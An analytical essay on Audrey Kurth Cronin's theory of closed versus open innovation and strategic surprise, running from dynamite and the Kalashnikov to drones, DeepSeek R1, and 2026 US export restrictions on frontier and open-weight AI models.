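# Audrey Kurth Cronin on Open and Closed Innovation and Strategic Surprise

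## What Cronin means by closed and open innovation

Audrey Kurth Cronin is an American scholar of international security who directs the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology. She became known for her work on terrorism, especially *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), which used data on 457 groups active since 1968 to explain how violent campaigns decline. She has also taught at the US National War College and advised members of Congress. In *Power to the People* (2020), she traced how dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle spread to anarchists and insurgents, and asked which of today's cheap devices might spread in the same way.

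A few months after her book on terrorism came out, Cronin (2020) made a related argument about American military planning in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, published in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College. She contends that US strategists still think with ideas from a period when governments built and guarded the decisive weapons. Commercial markets now produce much of what matters in war, she argues, and sell it to almost anyone. The United States should therefore expect strategic surprise, meaning a technological change in its security position that it has not prepared for. Her argument depends on a distinction between closed and open innovation.

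### The two models

Cronin uses "closed innovation" to mean technology that develops under the control of a state or a military and scientific elite. Her model case is nuclear weapons, and she also cites battleships, jet fighters and radar. She uses "open innovation" to mean technology that is driven by commerce and that the public can buy, use, change and combine. Such technology need not be open-source. An iPhone runs proprietary code but is open in her sense because anyone can buy one and use it in ways Apple never planned.

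| | Closed innovation | Open innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, through long-term programs | Companies in search of larger markets |
| Who sets requirements | The armed forces | Firms design for mass use; users add purposes of their own |
| Who has access | People with clearances | Almost anyone |
| Skill needed | Specialized science and engineering | Little, and often no understanding of how the device works |
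| How it improves | Step-by-step upgrades of known systems | Experiment and recombination by many users |
| How it spreads | Proliferation, which governments track | Diffusion, through markets and imitation |
| Examples | Nuclear weapons, the F-22 fighter, the Trident II missile | Smartphones, quadcopters, 3D printers |

The closed model involves slow, expensive improvement as well as secrecy. The military writes the requirements and contractors build to them. Costs then rise as planners upgrade systems such as the F-22 and the submarine-launched Trident II missile to reduce risk, meet stricter standards and protect the money already spent. The result is typically a better version of an existing system, such as a more accurate bomb or a stealthier aircraft.

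In open innovation, people the maker has never met can improve a technology. Cronin notes that an ordinary phone has about four times the computing power of the computer that drives NASA's Curiosity rover, and that its owner can use it to fly a small drone without knowing how either device works. College students build semiautonomous quadcopters, and hobbyists print firearms from downloaded files. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators used shortwave radios alongside their smartphones. Cronin calls a set of technologies that gain new uses in combination a "cluster."

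Cronin prefers the term "multiuse" to "dual use", which defense officials apply to technologies with parallel military and civilian applications. She rejects "dual use" because professionals, serious amateurs and ordinary consumers all use open technologies, and there is no fixed list of purposes.

### What she took from Chesbrough and Moor

Cronin cites Henry Chesbrough, a business scholar at Berkeley, and James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, in the footnote to the sentence that introduces the distinction. She does not specify which ideas she draws from each.

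Chesbrough gave "open innovation" its popular meaning in a 2003 book about corporate research. In his account, the older closed company relied on its own laboratories, while the open one brings in outside ideas and lets others exploit the ideas it has no use for. Chesbrough and Bogers (2014), in *Explicating Open Innovation*, define the practice as "a distributed innovation process based on purposively managed knowledge flows across organizational boundaries". The word "managed" is important because economists had long known that research leaks out of the firm that pays for it, but treated the leak as a cost the firm could do little about. Chesbrough claims that a firm can direct the flow through licenses, spin-offs, university programs, investments in startups and nondisclosure agreements.

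Cronin keeps Chesbrough's contrast between closed and open innovation, but she draws the boundary around the people whom a state or an elite allows access to a technology, rather than around an organization. For example, a defense contractor might build a stealth fighter by licensing a university's patent and sharing drawings with twenty suppliers under nondisclosure agreements. This is open innovation by Chesbrough's definition, but the fighter is thoroughly closed by Cronin's.

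Her usage is closer to that of Eric von Hippel, an MIT innovation scholar whose early work on "lead users" she also cites. For von Hippel and his co-author Carliss Baldwin, an innovation is open when all the information about it is a public good, free for anyone to use. Chesbrough and Bogers complain that these competing meanings have confused their field. Cronin in effect adds another meaning, since a drone maker can keep every design secret and still sell a technology that is open in her sense.

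One objection to Chesbrough also applies to Cronin. Paul Trott and Dap Hartmann argued in 2009 that "closed innovation" was a straw man and that no company had ever worked that way. Chesbrough and Bogers reply that the elements of openness existed earlier but combined into a new system as workers moved more freely between employers, universities grew more capable, and startups found venture capital. Cronin has a better answer for nuclear weapons, because governments did restrict access to the knowledge, but the objection is stronger against the rest of her closed category.

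Cronin seems to have taken her broader framework from Moor, who held that a technological revolution's importance depends on how far it has reached into society. Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, summarizes Moor's three stages. At the introduction stage, a technology is costly, few people use it, and many regard it as a curiosity. At the permeation stage, prices fall and devices become standard. At the power stage, the technology is cheap and common, and it affects even people who do not use it. Moor concluded that ethical problems multiply through these stages because more people are doing more kinds of things. Cronin's case for watching users as well as laboratories rests on a similar idea about security problems.

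Moor's stages also suggest some caution about Cronin's open and closed periods. A single technology can pass from a few hands to many over its life, so any given decade will contain both open and closed technologies. Cronin partly allows for this when she writes that the nuclear arsenals remain and that accessible technologies have joined them.

### Why the closed model lasted

Cronin attributes the persistence of the closed model to the way Americans and Europeans came to tell the history of war. In *From Crossbow to H-Bomb* (1962), Bernard and Fawn Brodie described weapons that developed slowly for most of history, then faster in the nineteenth century, and culminated in the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Martin van Creveld began *Technology and War* (1989) from the premise that technology permeates war completely and governs it. Cronin places both books in a single narrative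 in which the major powers concentrate increasingly lethal machines under their own control.

Cronin finds gaps in this account. Seventeenth-century rulers hired private contractors to supply their military power, and in ninth- and tenth-century Europe power became more widely distributed. In their 1973 edition, the Brodies themselves worried about the rising cost of major weapons and suspected that the Vietnam War had slowed technological development.

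Studies of the Second World War gave further grounds for doubt. Germany entered the war ahead of Britain in technology but got less out of radar, partly because the Luftwaffe resisted it and failed to develop an effective doctrine for it. The British integrated radar into every part of their air defense. American submarine commanders had trained in peacetime to stay hidden and rely on sonar, which worked badly against fast convoys of Japanese merchant ships. They used sonar to direct only 31 of 4,873 known US submarine attacks, and the Navy relieved thirty percent of its submarine commanders for cause in 1942. Historians thus had plenty of evidence that a machine's usefulness depends on training and organization. But the machines they studied belonged to armed forces, and the belief that such machines were the key to strategic advantage survived.

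The "revolution in military affairs", a school of thought from the end of the twentieth century, extended that belief to computers. Its proponents expected precision-guided munitions, surveillance satellites and networked command to take nearly all the guesswork out of war. Iraq's overwhelming defeat in 1991 seemed to confirm this. Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the right technology would create "dominant battlespace knowledge", which he saw as a condition of victory.

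Cronin grants that the focus on state-owned technology made sense for much of the century, when advanced weapons were often decisive. Her intellectual history probably doesn't fully explain why institutions kept that focus, because she shows what scholars and some officers wrote but not that their books shaped budgets. Her description of the closed model includes a simpler cause. Contractors want profits and the services want to protect sunk costs, so both have reason to prefer the next version of a familiar system, whatever they have read.

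### The turn of 1993

According to Cronin, the Pentagon was most confident in its own technology just as the rest of the US government was giving that technology away. In February 1993 the new Clinton administration published its plan, *Technology for America's Economic Growth*. Research funds and tax incentives shifted from defense to civilian industry, and companies turned decades of publicly funded work into products for a world market.

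Her examples are familiar technologies whose government backing is less well known. The Pentagon funded ARPANET, the research network that became the internet. Taxpayers paid for the Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellite network that phones use to determine their location. A National Science Foundation grant supported Google's founders while they developed their search engine. The major components of the smartphone, including the microchip, the touchscreen and the voice software behind Apple's Siri, derived from government programs.

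Military practice changed little. Commercial policy gave competitors and adversaries access to advanced information technology, but military planners still assumed that the United States would dominate it. Cronin calls this divergence disastrous. She links it to Chinese espionage, arguing that American secrets became easy to steal because Washington had chosen to privatize and share the digital technologies that made the theft possible.

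The direction of this change is hard to dispute, but the date is less certain. Cronin's own examples of tinkering include people who customized the Apple I and Apple II, computers of the 1970s. Chesbrough and Bogers list causes for the opening of corporate research, such as venture capital and the mobility of skilled workers, that arose without a decision in Washington. They also mention the Bayh-Dole rules of 1980, which let universities own inventions made with federal money. This evidence suggests that the Clinton plan endorsed and sped up a shift that was already under way. That weakens Cronin's image of a Pandora's box that the government opened in 1993, but it supports her practical conclusion, since a change with so many causes would be even harder to reverse than a policy.

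### Origin, access and ease of use

GPS is hard to classify under Cronin's definitions. It should count as closed because the state paid for it and the armed forces run it, but anyone with a phone can use it, which makes it open. Her two models treat state funding and public access as linked, although they are separate variables.

"Open" has at least three meanings in Cronin's article. It can refer to origin (who paid for and directed the work), access (who can get the result), or ease of use (how much a person has to know to use it). A consumer quadcopter is more or less open in all three senses, while GPS is open only in access and ease of use. CRISPR, a set of gene-editing tools that Cronin lists beside smartphones and drones, is open in access to the extent that hobbyists can buy simple kits, but serious work with it takes training that using a phone does not. A technology can also be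 open in origin but closed in access, as when a company develops something entirely with its own money and lets nobody outside use it.

The separation matters because different parts of Cronin's argument rely on different meanings of "open innovation," so evidence for one part may not support another. The danger from small groups and individuals depends on how easily they can get and use a technology. Whether a company or a government paid for the research makes no difference to someone who wants to drop a grenade from a drone. Her claim that the US military cannot innovate its way out of an open revolution depends much more on where the technology originates, because it concerns where the leading engineers work and who pays them.

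Cronin's example of closed innovation is the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the atomic bomb, which she uses as her starkest contrast with today's commercial AI research. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes the larger wartime research effort that the project came from. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, started the atomic work and ran dozens of other programs, on subjects from radar and rockets to penicillin and malaria. It spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts. Roughly 100 of those concerned fission, before the Army took over the atomic work in 1943.

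OSRD differed from Cronin's closed model, in which the military sets the requirements. At OSRD, civilian scientists chose the priorities with advice from officers, and Bush recalled that most of the worthwhile programs began in the sections where specialists met people who knew the problem from the field. A contract typically specified a problem and a date for a final report, and left the method to the researcher. The agency could review a project within a week. Gross and Sampat warn that much of this history comes from participants who had policies to promote, but they also have the agency's contract records. Cronin names radar as a closed technology, but the American radar program developed under OSRD, with a laboratory at MIT that employed over 4,000 people at its peak.

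OSRD was closed by Cronin's definition because security rules limited what its divisions could tell one another and the public had no access. It looks open by Chesbrough's, since it deliberately shared knowledge among universities, companies and Allied governments.

The Manhattan Project is therefore a fair symbol of restricted access but a misleading guide to how the American state innovated. The slow, incremental development that Cronin attributes to closed innovation fits the F-22 far better than the secret programs of the 1940s, which produced new kinds of weapons in under five years. Peacetime procurement seems a likelier cause of the slowness than secrecy. The wartime government also deliberately let some publicly funded technology pass into private ownership, half a century before 1993. When several companies refused to sign contracts that left their inventions at the government's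 disposal, Bush's committee wrote a new clause that gave contractors the first right to patent their inventions and gave the government a free license for defense purposes.

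## How open innovation leads to strategic surprise

Cronin believes that open innovation leads to surprise in several steps, which she describes in different parts of her article. The early steps are those of open innovation itself: people buy a cheap product, find new purposes for it, combine it with other products, and spread it through trade and imitation. The product's first effects appear in civilian life, where armed forces seldom look. They discover its military importance only after a war has begun, and they lose lives in the process.

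*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of Cronin's book, describes how clansmen in Mogadishu, Somalia, used handheld radios, cell phones and runners to bring entire neighborhoods out against a US raid on October 3, 1993. The American command had not expected them to gather so fast. The radios and phones were commercial goods, and the surprise came from the way people used them together.

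No step in this sequence guarantees the next. Most consumer products never matter in war, and a military that watches civilian markets might notice one that will. Cronin's claim that "technological surprise is inevitable now" is plausible for all new products over many years, but much less so for any particular product.

### The late nineteenth century

Cronin considers the second half of the nineteenth century the closest precedent for the present. People could buy wiring kits, chemicals and explosives at a hardware store or by mail. New magazines such as *Nature* and *Popular Science Monthly* explained science to readers without training, and no clear line divided amateur scientists from professionals.

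Her main examples are three inventions from this period. Alfred Nobel, who had experimented in a shed behind his family's home in Stockholm, patented dynamite in 1867. Guglielmo Marconi built a radio from homemade equipment in an attic in Bologna and patented it in 1896. Orville and Wilbur Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, flew a powered aircraft in 1903. Cronin writes that each invention cost less than $1,000 and that none came from a government program, "or arguably could have done so".

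The Wright brothers are the best evidence for Cronin's argument. The US War Department had given Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build a piloted aircraft. His aircraft crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew. But even the Wrights got some help from public institutions. They first asked the Smithsonian for reading on flight, and later used Weather Bureau wind records when choosing Kitty Hawk as a test site.

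Governments were more important to the other two inventors. The British Post Office, a government department, sponsored Marconi's demonstrations soon after he arrived in London in 1896. Nobel had worked in his father's firm, which made naval mines for Russia during the Crimean War. Cronin gives no source for the $1,000 figure, and it is hard to believe for Nobel, who developed his explosives through years of trials, during which an accident killed his brother.

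Cronin is therefore right that no government directed these inventions, but wrong if she means that governments contributed nothing to them. This matters for her comparison with the present because, by her own account, public programs produced much of today's open technology. The two periods are similar in how easily people could get new technology, but much less similar in who paid to develop it.

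Dynamite reached violent groups quickly. In Oregon, it sold for thirty-six cents a pound. Anarchists used it in a wave of attacks that spread to every continent except Antarctica and killed or injured thousands of civilians. Telegraph cables carried news of the bombings abroad, mass-market newspapers printed the details, and anarchist pamphlets urged readers to carry out similar attacks. Cronin concludes that by June 1914, when an assassin shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria, lethal technology, fast communications and small-group violence had all spread around the world.

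The assassination itself is a poor example of open technology. The archduke was shot with a pistol, and his killers got their weapons with help from officers in Serbian military intelligence. States had armed small groups in this way long before dynamite was invented.

In discussing the armies of 1914, Cronin points to civilian developments such as the telegraph, steel, precision machine tools, petroleum and stable high explosives, rather than the battleship race between Britain and Germany that historians often emphasize. Combined, these developments produced weapons to which the European powers had no effective answer. The armies adapted during the war by trial and error, with consequences she calls "cataclysmic".

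This is good evidence for her views on technology clusters and on how much armies lose by learning in wartime. It is weaker evidence that armies overlooked civilian inventions. By 1914 the major powers had already bought aircraft and radios and filled their shells with high explosives. They misjudged the effects of using industrial weapons in huge numbers, and the weapons that surprised them belonged to other states. Anarchist bombers surprised governments because governments did not expect private individuals to have such destructive power.

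### Lethal empowerment and dynamite

In *Power to the People*, Cronin developed a theory of "lethal empowerment" to predict which technologies nonstate groups and individuals will adopt for violence. She drew on Clayton Christensen, a business scholar who studied how cheap, simple products displace better ones. In Hammes's list of her criteria, such a technology is accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective and useful in many settings. It also belongs to a cluster of technologies that strengthen one another, has symbolic power and can be used in unexpected ways.

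Violent groups rarely have the money or expertise to develop complex technology, so they usually buy, steal, or repurpose technology that has been around for a while. Stiles (2023) notes in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People* that Cronin's examples include the airliners used in the September 11, 2001 attacks.

Dynamite meets all the criteria, and its history shows why officials missed the danger. Boyd Brown, a criminal justice scholar who reviewed the book in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), explains that armies wanted explosives for long-range artillery and found dynamite too unstable. Government experts had little reason to think about small bombs, and anarchists got ahead of them. Competitors copied Nobel's product, creating as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to restrict dynamite because mines and railroads needed it.

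Cronin found dynamite attacks in 52 countries between 1867 and 1934, and attacks became more common as the price of dynamite fell. According to Hammes, the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory.

These patterns are consistent with the theory, but they would probably have appeared even if access to dynamite had mattered little. Explosives makers had good reason to build near mines, railroads and industrial cities, where labor conflict was also common and anarchists found recruits. A circle with a radius of 150 miles is larger than England, so few large cities in industrial Europe can have been farther than that from an explosives factory. The price of dynamite fell during decades when anarchism and cheap newspapers were also spreading, and any of these changes could have contributed to the rise in attacks.

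Differences in the law offer a better test because they directly affected access to dynamite. Hammes reports that regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The United States failed to regulate dynamite, and bombings continued there. Anarchists and unionists carried out 216 between 1867 and 1934. This is the best evidence that availability mattered, but it isn't conclusive because European police forces had also started to cooperate across borders, which Cronin considers essential to defeating the bombers. Hammes also thinks the American attacks ended only when the country dealt with their social causes.

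### The Kalashnikov

The book's other main case is the Kalashnikov rifle, or AK-47, which the Soviet army adopted in the late 1940s. Stalin kept it secret and would not export it even to North Korea during the Korean War. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used it to win over allies and treated it as a kind of currency, since the ruble had no value outside the Soviet Union. China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany began making the rifle, and Yugoslavia reverse engineered it.

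Stiles notes that Cronin classifies the rifle's development as closed. The rifle was easy to use from the start, but insurgents could get it in large numbers only after governments had distributed it. The case therefore supports lethal empowerment, which concerns what people do with a weapon once they can get it, but it can't show that commercial innovation is more dangerous than state innovation. It also makes diffusion look less like an impersonal market process, because Moscow could have chosen not to share the rifle.

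Cronin connects the Kalashnikov's spread with a rise in rebel victories. Using figures from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of conflicts, she reports that rebels defeated state forces in 34.9 percent of wars between 1900 and 1949 and in 55 percent after 1950. She cautions that the rifle was not the only cause.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft, a political scientist who studied wars between very unequal opponents, gives the same figure of 34.9 percent in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005). He took most of his data from the same project, and he also covers the nineteenth century. The weaker side won 11.8 percent of these wars from 1800 to 1849, 20.5 percent from 1850 to 1899, 34.9 percent from 1900 to 1949, and 51.2 percent from 1950 to 1999. Its share of victories had therefore almost tripled before any insurgents had Kalashnikovs.

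The increase after 1950 also looks smaller in absolute numbers. Each of the last two periods contains 43 wars, so the weaker side won 15 in the first and 22 in the second. Arreguín-Toft defines the two sides as states or coalitions of states, though he expects the same dynamics in wars between governments and rebels. If Cronin's percentages come from this series, they may not measure the kind of rebel success her argument depends on.

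Scholars disagree about what caused the trend. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in an article also titled *How the Weak Win Wars*, considers an explanation close to Cronin's, in which modern small arms spread to poorer countries and made them too hard to conquer and occupy. He prefers to explain the trend by strategy, arguing that weak forces tend to lose when they meet a conventional attack head-on and to win when they avoid battle and drag out the war. After 1945, movements from Algeria to Vietnam copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods, so more weak forces fought this second way.

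Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, attribute insurgents' growing success to changes in the armies that fought them. In their data on 286 insurgencies, great powers defeated the insurgents in 81 percent of cases before the First World War and only 40 percent afterward. This turning point came about thirty years before the Kalashnikov. Before mechanization, armies took their food from local people and learned a great deal about local politics in the process. Mechanized armies brought their own supplies and lost that contact, which made it harder to tell insurgents from civilians. Lyall and Wilson also find that states lost more often when insurgents had outside support.

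The rifle may still have contributed. Guerrillas need weapons, and much of their outside support consisted of Soviet and Chinese arms. To isolate the rifle's effect, a researcher would have to compare similar rebellions with and without it, because success rates for whole half-centuries can show only that its spread coincided with the later part of a much longer trend.

### Objections to the theory

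Deborah Avant, a political scientist, asked in the roundtable why Cronin had chosen dynamite and the Kalashnikov over other innovations, such as other small arms. Cronin replied that no other firearm has had a comparable effect on political violence. Kalashnikovs kill about a quarter of a million people a year, she wrote, and are five to ten times as widespread as the next most common family of rifles. She added that the book also examines explosives that failed to catch on, including guncotton and gelignite.

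Cronin's reply justifies studying the two weapons but does not fully answer Avant's question. A study of successful weapons can show what they had in common, but not how many others had the same features and failed to spread. Her failed explosives are the right sort of comparison, but she covers them in two pages, by her own page references. The ten criteria are also broad. Avant observed that nearly all of them describe beneficial innovations too, and a kitchen knife meets at least seven. The criteria are probably more useful as a checklist for people already suspicious of a technology than for predicting which one will spread.

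Luigi Lonardo, who reviewed the book for *Terrorism and Political Violence*, found that Cronin implied the causal mechanisms more than she explained them. She shows that access and violence rose together, but says less about how one produced the other. In his account of the anarchists, Hammes suggests that successful bombings attracted recruits, who carried out more bombings and improved their tactics. That helps to explain how a campaign grows once it has started, but not why anarchists used dynamite for violence on such a scale when millions of miners and farmers who had it did not. A full answer would need to include political motives, which Cronin deliberately gives less attention because other terrorism scholars have concentrated on them.

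Avant's larger objection was that Cronin treats states as the source of order and everyone else as a source of anarchy. Avant argued that new technology also helps states do harm, citing American drone strikes and disinformation by political leaders. Cronin answered that her book is about nonstate groups and describes many abuses by governments, from the use of a Gatling gun against strikers at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892 to the Soviet suppression of Hungary in 1956. She wants a middle way between repression and what she sees as American neglect of the danger from individuals and small groups.

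This shows that Cronin isn't naive about governments, but it doesn't settle whether open technology shifts power away from them. She writes in *Parameters* that technology companies and authoritarian states such as China and Russia are now centralizing power, and that surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic helped those states. The phones and cameras that empower a small group can also help a government find the group's members. Because her book is about what nonstate groups gain, it cannot show whether they gain more than governments do.

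In their 2016 article *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli questioned how easily military technology spreads. They argued that drone warfare requires industrial capacity, trained organizations and supporting infrastructure, which many states lack. A military that buys a drone also has to maintain it, communicate with it and act on the information it collects.

The Gillis' argument is strong against anyone who expects cheap drones to make small groups the equals of major air forces. Cronin makes the more modest claim that private actors can now perform functions that once required an army, at a lower level of competence but "good enough to kill". Hammes gives an example from 2017, when the Islamic State flew 70 missions in 24 hours with a mix of commercial and homemade drones and almost stopped Iraqi forces from moving. But the Gillis' point about organization applies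 here too, because 70 flights in a day take pilots, supplies and planning. The example is therefore better evidence of what an organized armed group can do than of what an individual can do with a store-bought drone.

### Why public innovation still surprises

Open innovation takes place in public, so the surprise it causes is harder to explain than the surprise caused by a secret weapons program. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) look to governments for an explanation in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and requires a major response. By their account, the surprised party must be a decision maker, so a development can qualify even if it is common knowledge among engineers.

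They also distinguish between the stages at which a technology can cause surprise. They argue that a new invention is less likely to surprise governments than it once was, because so much research is now public, but that governments find it harder to foresee its timing, its new uses, how fast it will spread and how it will be combined with other technologies. This agrees with Cronin's emphasis on users. One of their examples is the consumer drone, which soldiers have adapted in Ukraine.

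The paper's case study is R1, an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 shocked policymakers in Washington, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, but it did not shock most AI researchers. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the paper, R1 had been visible for months in Chinese academic papers, patents and commercial activity.

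Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the shock partly to a lack of regular contact between officials and the researchers who followed Chinese work, and partly to a failure of imagination. US export controls had limited China's access to the most advanced chips, and China watchers assumed that better hardware was always the answer. Chinese engineers instead tailored their software to the hardware they had. The technique was decades old, but it had fallen out of favor as computing power became cheap.

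Warnings are easier to recognize after the event than before it. An analyst in 2024 would presumably have found similar signs of many projects that came to nothing, and Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge that the main difficulty is deciding which developments will matter. As more information becomes public, analysts have more evidence but also more to sort through.

R1 also differs from Cronin's examples, such as dynamite, which surprised governments because users found a purpose that its maker had not intended. DeepSeek reached a well-known goal by a route that Washington had not considered. In this respect R1 resembles the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, at least five years earlier than US intelligence had expected. That bomb came from one of the most closed programs in history, so closed innovation can also lead to strategic surprise.

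Openness therefore changes what a government must do to avoid surprise, though it does not determine whether the government will be surprised. A government facing a closed program needs to uncover secrets, while one facing open innovation needs to pick out a few important developments from a mass of public information and persuade busy officials to act on them. Langan Riekhof and Lin list several reasons officials fail to act that are not specific to technology, including the belief that an event cannot happen, preoccupation with current crises, and barriers between agencies.

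Cronin's word "inevitable" is too strong for the shock over R1 if regular conversations with AI researchers could have prevented it. Her claim is more convincing when she applies it to open innovation as a whole. No government can follow every use that millions of people might find for the things they buy, so it will miss some, though closer attention can reduce the number.

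## Whether AI fits the open model

In her 2020 article, Cronin presents AI as a leading case of open innovation. The US government ran the Manhattan Project in secret, while private companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, now drive research in machine learning. Cronin notes that J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi left universities for the Manhattan Project partly because Los Alamos was a center of pioneering research. Comparable work in computing now happens in companies, and researchers have moved there.

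Her figures are weaker than the contrast itself. She writes that worldwide spending on AI research would reach $35.8 billion in 2019, up 44 percent in a year. Her source, the market research firm International Data Corporation, was estimating spending on AI systems, which would include a bank's purchase of fraud-detection software. The figure shows that the market was growing, but not who paid for research. Cronin also gives commercial companies a ten-year lead over the Pentagon. She takes this from a book by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Carol Ann Browne, and she names Microsoft as an example of the lead.

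There is little doubt that sensitive technology has shifted toward the private sector. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith recalls that government laboratories and classified programs once held much of America's most sensitive technology. He argues that an extraordinary share is now in private companies, including the laboratories that build the most capable AI.

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and Amazon and Google were competing in the same field. Cronin also warned that without clear ethical principles and a deep understanding of history, American companies were as likely as the US military to set off an arms race by accident. This warning fits her closed model better than her open one, because it concerns a few rich organizations competing to build something very difficult. Most of her examples of open innovation involve many people tinkering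 with something cheap.

Cronin seems to distinguish two levels of AI. The only AI on her list of open technologies is "simple forms of artificial intelligence accessible to all". Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist who reviewed *Power to the People* in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, writes that Cronin thought non-state groups were unlikely to obtain or adopt "full artificial intelligence" but would use autonomous and semiautonomous systems.

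"Full" is vague, but if it means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, the prediction no longer holds. By June 2026 hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, one of the strongest models then available. An armed group had to get past the maker's safeguards to use it, but did not need a laboratory or a state sponsor.

Cronin's later public remarks on AI are brief and mostly concern other matters. In a 2023 paper, summarized in ExpertFile's *Audrey Kurth Cronin*, she called the major technology companies geopolitical actors with more resources and power than most nation-states. In July 2025 she said that building new energy infrastructure for AI was a chance to protect the power supply against cyberattacks. *Critical Crossroads* (Regan, 2026) reports that she moderated a series called Geopolitics in the Age of AI during the 2025–26 academic year. According to *The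 Power of Principles* (Fixter, 2026), she interviewed Charles Dunlap, a retired general and military lawyer, in October 2026, and he spoke of a "democratization of lethality". His phrase resembles her theory. Cronin does not appear to have said whether today's AI models are open or closed, so applying her distinction to them extends her argument beyond what she has written.

### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. The leading American ones are open in origin, since companies fund them and decide what to build. They are also easy to use, because customers give instructions in ordinary language. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that Fable can carry out lengthy tasks autonomously.

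Cronin's open technologies are ones that the public can buy, use, change and combine. Frontier AI models fit this description only in part. Customers can pay to use a model and connect it to other software, but the company that sells access runs the model on computers it controls and keeps the weights secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model.

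Few outsiders could build a rival to a frontier model. Kahn cites an estimate that Meta alone was spending $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Training models accounts for only part of that, but the total is far more than the cost of the workshop inventions that Cronin prices at under $1,000. Only a frontier model's maker can experiment with the model itself, though other people can freely try new uses for it.

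Companies sometimes restrict access further. Anthropic, which makes Fable, also has a model called Mythos that can combine software flaws into a working attack and carry it out on its own. Anthropic gave access to Mythos to a coalition of companies that run critical infrastructure.

On June 12, 2026, the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it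 as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. When Google announced an AI institute in Beijing in 2017, it said that "the science of AI has no borders", which Cronin quotes as a sign of how global the industry had become.

Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The company replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find. The government lifted its controls on Mythos after two weeks and on Fable a few days later.

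The administration also pressed OpenAI that month to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to users the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). After a Commerce Department center tested the model, OpenAI set the public release for July 9. A White House official denied that companies needed permission and pointed to a June 2 executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. Kahn thinks the United States was running a licensing system while denying it had one.

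For a few weeks, access to some of the world's most capable models depended on nationality or government approval, much as access to a closed weapons program does. The government had not paid for these models or set their requirements. It could still restrict them with one letter because only a few companies make frontier models, and those companies keep them on computers they control. Nineteenth-century governments could not restrict dynamite this way because competitors soon copied it in dozens of versions.

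Kahn reports that the restrictions also led customers, especially in Europe, to conclude that they should not rely on American frontier models for anything essential. More companies began to consider models they could download and run themselves.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. A user with suitable hardware can run the model privately, train it further, or remove parts of its behavior. All four of Cronin's verbs apply to these models, including "change", which largely does not apply to hosted frontier models.

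The most capable open-weight models come from China, Kahn writes. Testifying to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate dates from January 2026 and covers Chinese models in general, so it is only a rough guide to how far the best open-weight model now trails the frontier.

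A gap of some months matters a great deal to companies competing for customers, but less to someone who needs a model to do one particular harmful thing, because an older model may already be able to do it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly wants policymakers to judge Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. Cronin's remark that private actors need only be "good enough to kill" also applies here.

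Chinese models have spread widely. Alibaba's Qwen family has over 100,000 derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In November and December 2025, Chinese laboratories produced seven of the site's ten most downloaded models, including derivatives of models by DeepSeek, the company whose R1 model had shocked Washington that January. Both figures are from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), as reported by longform.social. They show strong interest among developers but not continued use, since someone can download a model and try it only once.

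Evidence from individual companies is more informative. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published an investigation into American firms' use of Chinese models. Airbnb told them that it ran customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model assisted in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarized roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one.

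This is diffusion in Cronin's sense, and it is unusually hard to observe. A government can count imported drones at a port, but a free download leaves no sale to record, so spending figures are a poor measure of how many businesses use a model. Much of this use is difficult to track, according to one of the chairs' main findings in the report posted by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

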